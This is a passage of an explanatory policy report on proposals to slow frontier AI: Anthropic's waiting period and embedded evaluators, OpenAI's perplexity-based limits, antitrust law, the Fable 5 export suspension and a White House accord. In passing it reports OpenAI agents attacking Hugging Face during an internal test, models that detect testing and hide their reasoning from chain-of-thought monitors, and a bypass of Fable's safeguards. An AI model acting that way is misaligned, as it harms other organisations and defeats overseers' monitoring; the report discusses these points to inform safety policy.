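Because outsiders never saw the original date, critics could joke after the announcement that Anthropic had missed its own schedule and called the delay moral restraint. Amodei's answer to such doubts is embedded evaluators, which he describes as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. METR could look for the original schedule in Anthropic's internal records, but its published assessment only covers the period up to October 29, a month before the announcement, so it can't settle whether Anthropic missed its schedule.

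### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but the company decides what goes into them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, who conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything, because some details would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to read the private material and tell the public what they conclude.

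Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR reports about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

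Hiding the architecture could be a serious limitation. Some design changes make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and METR may have to take Anthropic's word that a new design is still easy to monitor.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic reached these terms after a dispute. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

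Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He argues that six people trying to read everything an AI company produces would miss a lot, and he wants their number to grow as models become more capable. John Strand, who runs another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

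A small team with good access can find serious problems, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report, but it can't rule out problems in places it didn't have time to look. A waiting period would require constantly checking which model each of thousands of automated jobs was using, which would take either many more people or very good automated records.

### Do the measures have enough force?

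Mowshowitz supports most of what Amodei proposes but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to cheat. He doesn't know how to write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or SpaceXAI would find hard to game. He thinks Anthropic could game one too, because it already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it takes more seriously. Big labs already test their models before release, so a law that only required tests might change little. He also thinks the promise to give evaluators employee-like access hasn't been fully met in practice, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

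Amodei would address part of this by giving the agency the power to block models. A company has good reason to take a test seriously if failing would stop it from training its next model. But the law would still have to say who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear, as it was for GPT-6 Astra. The agency could have stopped Astra's release if OpenAI had to show that the model was safe, but not if the agency had to prove it dangerous.

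A regulator with that much power could also abuse it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process, and in June he asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. These safeguards are reasonable but much less detailed than the powers they would restrain.

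### Would the rules favor incumbents?

Le Pogam also complains that frontier companies can afford many lawyers, so they can help write the rules and then shut everyone else out. Hot Air makes the charge more personal. It claims that Anthropic, its investors and their friends built or funded most of the organizations qualified to do the auditing, and that the law would therefore put Anthropic's associates in charge of its competitors.

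Amodei replies that this has "never been our intent", and that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate. The principles would also allow government employees to do the evaluations, and the June proposal would assign evaluators to companies. If Congress kept those parts, Anthropic would have little control over who evaluated its rivals. The criticism applies more to the current voluntary system, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

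A critic quoted by Hot Air objects to who would count as a frontier company, saying Anthropic has circulated sample legislation in Congress that covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. A 10²⁵ threshold would have covered GPT-4 in 2023. At typical efficiency and $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, a training run with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

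If the critic describes the draft correctly, this is a real problem and is hard to reconcile with Amodei's reply. Congress could easily fix the problem by choosing a higher number and raising it as training runs grow.

The waiting period itself doesn't obviously favor the leaders. It would apply to companies whose models advance the frontier, while a startup well behind them could use its best model for research immediately. But the fixed costs of audits, secure clusters and embedded evaluators would hurt a small company more than a large one, particularly if the small company had just crossed the threshold.

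### The timing around Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and announced the delay 11 days later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. They had briefly fallen below their $83 offer price the week before and traded at $98.85 after the announcement.

Critics suspected Anthropic of marketing well before the listing. In June, when the company first raised the possibility of a slowdown, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said it didn't plan to take that option and called the idea a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of its share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic wanted the government to save people from Anthropic.

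Marcus's description fits less well now that Anthropic has delayed a model, held back releases and moved more than 100 people. Amodei says some of the delays have been costly. Anthropic also announced the latest measures after the listing, so they can't have raised the price at which it first sold its shares. But the September essay came before the listing, and the company's founders and employees still benefit when the share price rises. A one-day rise is weak evidence of anyone's motives, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the business much, which may reassure other companies considering something similar.

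The essay also didn't satisfy the safety advocates who were once Anthropic's closest allies. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### How other AI companies responded

The leaders of several rival companies endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Sam Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported. According to Parekh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV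 Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

Altman's promise is some evidence for the race to the top, since OpenAI announced an evaluator program two months later, though with less access than METR has at Anthropic. But the executives endorsed a general plan in September, and Amodei proposed the waiting period 11 weeks later, so their support doesn't commit them to it.

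Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Constantin reports that on November 29, the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's latest gains to self-improvement.

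## OpenAI's proposed limits on how capable AI becomes

A few hours after Amodei published his principles for a federal law on November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards for the AI industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how far AI exceeds human abilities, and say companies should prove they have adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. They would measure those steps partly with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for that measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

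### Limits relative to people, and proof of safeguards

Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI system if it were far beyond what they can understand. "I don't want to be a Labrador," Altman said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Suppose an honest AI system ran a country's power grid better than any engineer could, and officials approved its plans because they couldn't follow them well enough to object. People would no longer be making the decisions, even though the system had done nothing wrong. Most proposals for slowing AI assume instead that the danger comes from systems that don't do what people want.

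Altman and Brockman's first principle is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They want society to decide how large the gap between superintelligence and people should be, and they say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it.

The second principle would affect companies sooner. Before passing a capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the test would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

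Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Business Today, Brockman said this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki suggests that companies might have to invent a successor before they pass the first limit.

Monitorability is a sensible first test because much other safety evidence depends on it. If a model detects that it's being tested and hides its reasoning, its good behavior in the test is weak evidence that it's safe.

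### How perplexity works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarizes how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a test text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

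Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, which average 1.386, and the exponential of that average gives a score of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

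Researchers usually report the logarithm, which is 1.386 in this example. They call it log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and pretraining mostly consists of reducing it.

### What OpenAI published

Pachocki released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining but hasn't had the later training that makes it a useful product. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

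The first two columns of numbers below are equivalent if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The third is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
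| A later model, not named | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% | Unknown |

A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would be as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki expects such a drop to bring more "transformative capabilities" but says he doesn't know which ones. He also concedes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

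That uncertainty is the best argument for a general measure, because a company can only write tests for specific dangers that someone has thought of, such as hacking skill. The uncertainty also makes it hard to choose a threshold, since nobody can say how a model at 0.72 would differ in what it does from one at 0.70.

Pachocki's main fear is that AI will start making discoveries about pretraining. OpenAI gave its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began solving one after another. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that monitoring probably couldn't keep up. He attributes most of the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation.

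The comparison with mathematics may overstate how fast progress would be, because a new training method needs experiments on expensive computers, as Pachocki partly acknowledges. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also doubts that the lower score necessarily explains the jump in mathematical ability, because many things about the models were improving at the same time.

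Perplexity is useful for enforcing a limit because a company could estimate, before paying for a training run, whether the model would cross the limit. Companies can often predict a large model's loss, which determines its perplexity, from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but they usually can't predict which new skills will emerge.

### Why laboratories' scores are hard to compare

Different companies' models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/16. The first treats it as one token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The second splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each piece a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. The second model appears much better even though both predicted the word equally well.

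Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks companies may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides a model's total uncertainty by the length of the text, so how the model splits words doesn't affect the result. Both models in the example have 4 bits of uncertainty over seven letters, or 0.57 bits per byte.

Microsoft has already published one direct comparison. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about the same as the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Suleyman's statement in Mowshowitz. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and had permission to use OpenAI's private test text. A rival such as Google would need access to that text or a new shared test.

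Any shared test would favor some companies over others. A model trained on a lot of code usually predicts code better than one trained mainly on books, even if the two are equally capable overall. OpenAI notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason.

A limit would also give companies close to it a reason to want worse test scores, when they normally want good ones. Such a company could remove training data that resembled the test, which would make its model look weaker without making it much less capable at other work. Outside evaluators would therefore need to keep their test texts secret, use many kinds of text, and run the tests themselves.

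InfoCom reports that nobody outside OpenAI can yet verify its figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for the change. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, even if people can at first compare only models from the same company. Anthropic may have to wait because its legal quiet period after listing its shares lasts until December 14, and investors could ask why its filing left out such an important number.

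### Gains that perplexity misses

A perplexity test measures how well a model predicts each token immediately, so a reasoning model's intermediate work doesn't improve its base model's score. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at using tools without making it better at predicting text.

This is a big omission. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet even GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of the progress of the next two and a half years.

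A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage companies to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI had some of its security failures. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning and wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Those limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements to account for such gains.

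Perplexity is also hard to interpret near its minimum. Some text is unpredictable however intelligent the reader, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Suppose the minimum were 0.60. A model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of its avoidable error, and reaching 0.65 would remove half of the rest. Equal steps on the scale could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability. OpenAI expects smaller gains to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

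Altman and Brockman's first principle would limit AI relative to people, so it needs a different kind of measurement. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that standard, AI passed humans years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most work. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, can be used to rank models but not to measure how far a model exceeds human understanding.

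### No number, no enforcer and no defined role for government

OpenAI hasn't proposed a first limit. Pachocki names 0.68 to 0.70 as the range where he expects new capabilities, but he doesn't say that companies should stop there. According to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), he also doesn't specify how good monitoring must be before they continue, or who would verify it. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) adds that Altman and Brockman don't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

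Choosing a limit would be contentious because some companies' models are more capable than others'. A limit of 0.70 would stop the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up. If OpenAI built a model above the agreed limit before the limit took effect, its rivals would probably demand that it stop using the model or let them match it.

Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, 2026). He and Brockman were more specific in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. It also raised the possibility of limiting how much frontier capabilities grow each year.

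Altman and Brockman's new statement leaves the role of governments open and doesn't tie their proposed limits to a law or an agency. Diario TI describes this as the central difference from Amodei's plan, in which the law would decide instead of companies. OpenAI does support some government involvement. It called for mandatory national safety rules in September, and later that month its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued for compatible national and international standards, with the United States leading. Pachocki wrote the same month, as paraphrased by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, that OpenAI couldn't manage the risks alone and that someone had to enforce safety commitments.

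### Why a private agreement to slow down is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret as agreements that restrain competition unreasonably. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and plain agreements between rivals to reduce output, as illegal without considering their benefits. For most others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

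AI companies compete largely by making their models more capable. If they agreed not to exceed a certain level of capability, a court could see this as an agreement to withhold better products from customers. The companies would argue that the limit was a safety standard. No court appears to have ruled on such an agreement, but two older cases are discouraging for the companies' argument.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled by accepting a court order against such agreements. AI companies that agreed to delay a dangerous technology would have a better motive than carmakers delaying a protective one, but a good motive may not be enough to make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members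 from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that rivals can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

Criminal penalties can reach $100 million for a company, or more if the gains or losses were large enough, and ten years in prison for an executive. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for conduct such as secret price fixing, so a public agreement on safety would be more likely to bring civil suits. Customers who won those suits could collect three times their losses.

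### Cooperation with less legal risk

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can slow down on its own without violating it. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's September pause raise little concern if each company decided independently. An offer to slow down if a rival does the same is riskier, because the FTC has acted against companies for inviting competitors to collude even when nobody accepted.

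Rival companies can usually publish safety research, report security threats to each other and develop common tests without much antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. Companies should avoid exchanging prices, release dates or detailed training plans, because doing so could help them coordinate business decisions.

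A 1984 law, which Congress later expanded, also reduces the antitrust risk for registered joint research projects and standards organizations. Courts weigh the benefits of their work, and successful plaintiffs generally collect only their actual losses. But the law generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts a member's other research, so companies that registered a joint project could still face antitrust liability for agreeing to cap training.

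OpenAI's proposal includes both kinds of cooperation. Companies could probably agree on how to measure perplexity, and each publish their scores, without much danger. It would be much more dangerous for all of them to promise to stop at 0.70.

In September Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start earning the public's confidence, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wanted government support mainly for international coordination. He was right about independent auditors and safety cases, which a company can adopt alone. The common limits he endorsed two months later are harder to reconcile with that position because they depend on rivals agreeing to them.

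### What government involvement could change

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they carry out a joint plan. They describe the plan in detail, and the department's Antitrust Division tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. During the pandemic in 2020, the division promised to answer some requests within a week of receiving the necessary information. It told Eli Lilly and five other companies that it wouldn't challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments.

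A favorable letter would greatly reduce the chance of a federal lawsuit, but it wouldn't give OpenAI immunity. The division can change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind the FTC, customers or state attorneys general, several of whom are already suing OpenAI. It doesn't bind foreign regulators either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

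Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials had known about the program and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies hadn't followed it.

A statute would solve most of the domestic problem. If Congress or an agency it authorized set the limit, each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. The limit would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. AI companies can lobby for such a law together because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims since 1961.

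The Defense Production Act might let companies agree on limits without a new law. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits if they follow the rules. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. For AI, the administration would first have to find a threat to national defense that justified the agreement, which is unlikely if the president believes that faster AI development makes the country safer.

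## The Trump administration's case for speed and the September 2026 accord

President Trump wants American companies to develop AI quickly, and his administration has mostly left safety to the companies themselves. But in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for 18 days, using a power that normally applies to exports of goods and technology.

### A race to win

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration turned that view into policy in July with America's AI Action Plan. The plan's goal is "global AI dominance", and its introduction, which Chiang reproduces, says the AI race "is America's to win". At the launch, Trump compared AI to a baby that had to thrive and said, "We can't stop it with politics."

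The plan's three parts cover faster innovation, more American data centers and power plants, and diplomacy. Trump signed orders the same day to speed up federal permits for data centers and promote exports of American AI. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* concludes that the administration will use its powers to keep government from slowing AI down but may be unable to free companies from state and local rules. In 2026, the White House proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

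The Action Plan did address some risks. For example, it called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for national security risks. But the tests were meant to keep the government informed, and companies didn't have to wait for the results.

### The voluntary review of new models

The administration became more cautious after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at hacking. In late May 2026, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models, then abruptly postponed the signing. He signed a nearly identical version on June 2 (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The main change shortened the time the government could examine a model before the developer shared it with other partners, from up to 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the signed order.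 Some industry officials had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the review. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose which companies got it next. Under the order, every step is voluntary, and nothing in the section on the review authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

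A model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside this review. The review also covers only the period before release, so a company could use the new model to build its successor while officials were still testing it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would instead restrict research but not sales.

### How the government took Claude Fable 5 offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

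On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

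Anthropic said the bypass was too minor to justify a recall. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable found some software vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but the Commerce Department has published no evidence against them.

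On June 26 the department let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

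Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the president's order had disclaimed any power to require approval, but that disclaimer applied only to the new voluntary review and did not affect the Commerce Department's older powers over exports.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Applying one to an AI model, and to access to that model, was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

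It isn't clear that letting a foreigner use a chatbot counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has exported it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or source code. The department has usually treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best counterargument is probably that a foreign lab could copy some of Fable's abilities by asking it enough questions and training a weaker model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But under the rules, merely potential access to technology isn't a release.

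The letter also went further than the regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered foreigners from every country. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so companies still don't know how a court would rule on a future letter like it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed that no other agency had reviewed it and said no such review was required. He denied that the decision was "based on a phone call", after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. The committee's senior Democrat objected to making policy through private letters, and a Texas Republican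 asked whether Congress should examine the department's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

Kessler also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review. That makes the review much less voluntary in practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it accepted a government request to start with a small group of trusted partners but objected that this "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

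The suspension was a political limit, because the model worked and officials stopped people from using it. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models. Anthropic was still allowed to train models, but a lab with many foreign researchers could lose a lot of research time if such a ban lasted months. The administration showed that it can stop a release within hours, without a new law or a public explanation, but not that it would do so to slow AI progress in general.

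### The accord, clause by clause

On September 29 Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Brockman signed during OpenAI's 11-day pause.

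Most of the page describes four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and the White House set dates for the controls on December 3.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
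|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
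| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the staff and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord's first promise covers training as well as products, so it would apply to the kind of internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The accord also names biological and chemical threats, which the June review leaves out.

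The promise about auditors is weaker. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord specifies no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The accord also doesn't require auditors to publish anything or give them the power to stop a training run. Under the December schedule, a company could hire an auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check.

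The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations. The meetings carry some antitrust risk, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it imposes no penalty on a signatory that does nothing. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to comply, but that would penalize the company for the false claim rather than for lacking the controls.

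The accord sets no limit on how capable models may become or how fast companies may build them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still improve safety at companies that had weaker controls than Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had already promised to admit outside evaluators. President Biden got similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and those didn't prevent the incidents of 2026.

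### A new name and a task force

Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces the change under the title "The Era of Super Intelligence". The order applies to new documents where the law permits, and Trump asked officials to draft a legal definition within 60 days. The name could cause trouble if Congress ever limits superintelligence in the usual sense of the word, because the new term also covers ordinary government chatbots.

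On October 4 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others and report on AI's risks and opportunities.

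The force met the six signatories on December 3 to set the accord's dates. The White House said they also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that are relevant to cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Ferguson's membership may matter because his agency is already investigating some of the companies. But the force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, so it seems unlikely to recommend a slowdown.

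### National power and economic growth

The Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. This is plausible. In hacking, for example, a government that gets a much better model first can fix flaws in its own software before an enemy finds them, and can search the enemy's software for others. How long the United States could safely wait depends on the size of its lead over China, which is disputed.

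Advocates of pacing reply that a powerful model adds to national power only if the country can control and protect it. If a foreign government steals the weights, American spending has helped a rival. If the model's agents attack American companies, as OpenAI's did, faster development has made the country less secure. These are good reasons to strengthen security before the next training run, but they don't justify delaying the run once security is adequate.

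The economic argument depends on how much AI will raise growth, and estimates vary widely. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add nearly 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth for a decade. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that the total gain over ten years would be about 0.7%. In a $30 trillion economy, a one-month delay would reduce annual output by about $38 billion on the first estimate and less than $2 billion on the second. Both estimates predate the current models, so they may be too low.

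Both figures also rest on the assumption that delaying the best model by a month delays all of AI's benefits by a month. This probably overstates the effect of a delay, because most businesses are still learning to use existing models.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, asked in 2023 how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for very fast growth. If doubling someone's income is equally valuable however rich they are, the acceptable risk in his model is about one in three. If extra income loses its value faster, which many economists find more realistic, the acceptable risk falls to a few percent. It rises again if AI also makes people live longer, because longer lives stay valuable even to the rich.

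### Medical benefits

That makes medicine the strongest argument for speed. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. About 10 million people die of cancer every year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a one-month delay in reaching that point would mean about 83,000 more deaths.

A month's delay would still save more lives than it lost, even ignoring future generations, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, a risk of that size amounts to roughly 83,000 expected deaths. Supporters of speed can answer that nobody has shown a month's delay reduces the risk at all, and that a delay could increase it by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether companies and governments would use the extra time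 well.

Delay may also do less harm than this calculation suggests. New drugs usually need years of clinical trials, which a better model can't speed up much, although it might identify better drugs to test. A government could also exempt medical research from a slowdown, as Amodei would exempt safety research from his waiting period.

### The danger of giving officials control

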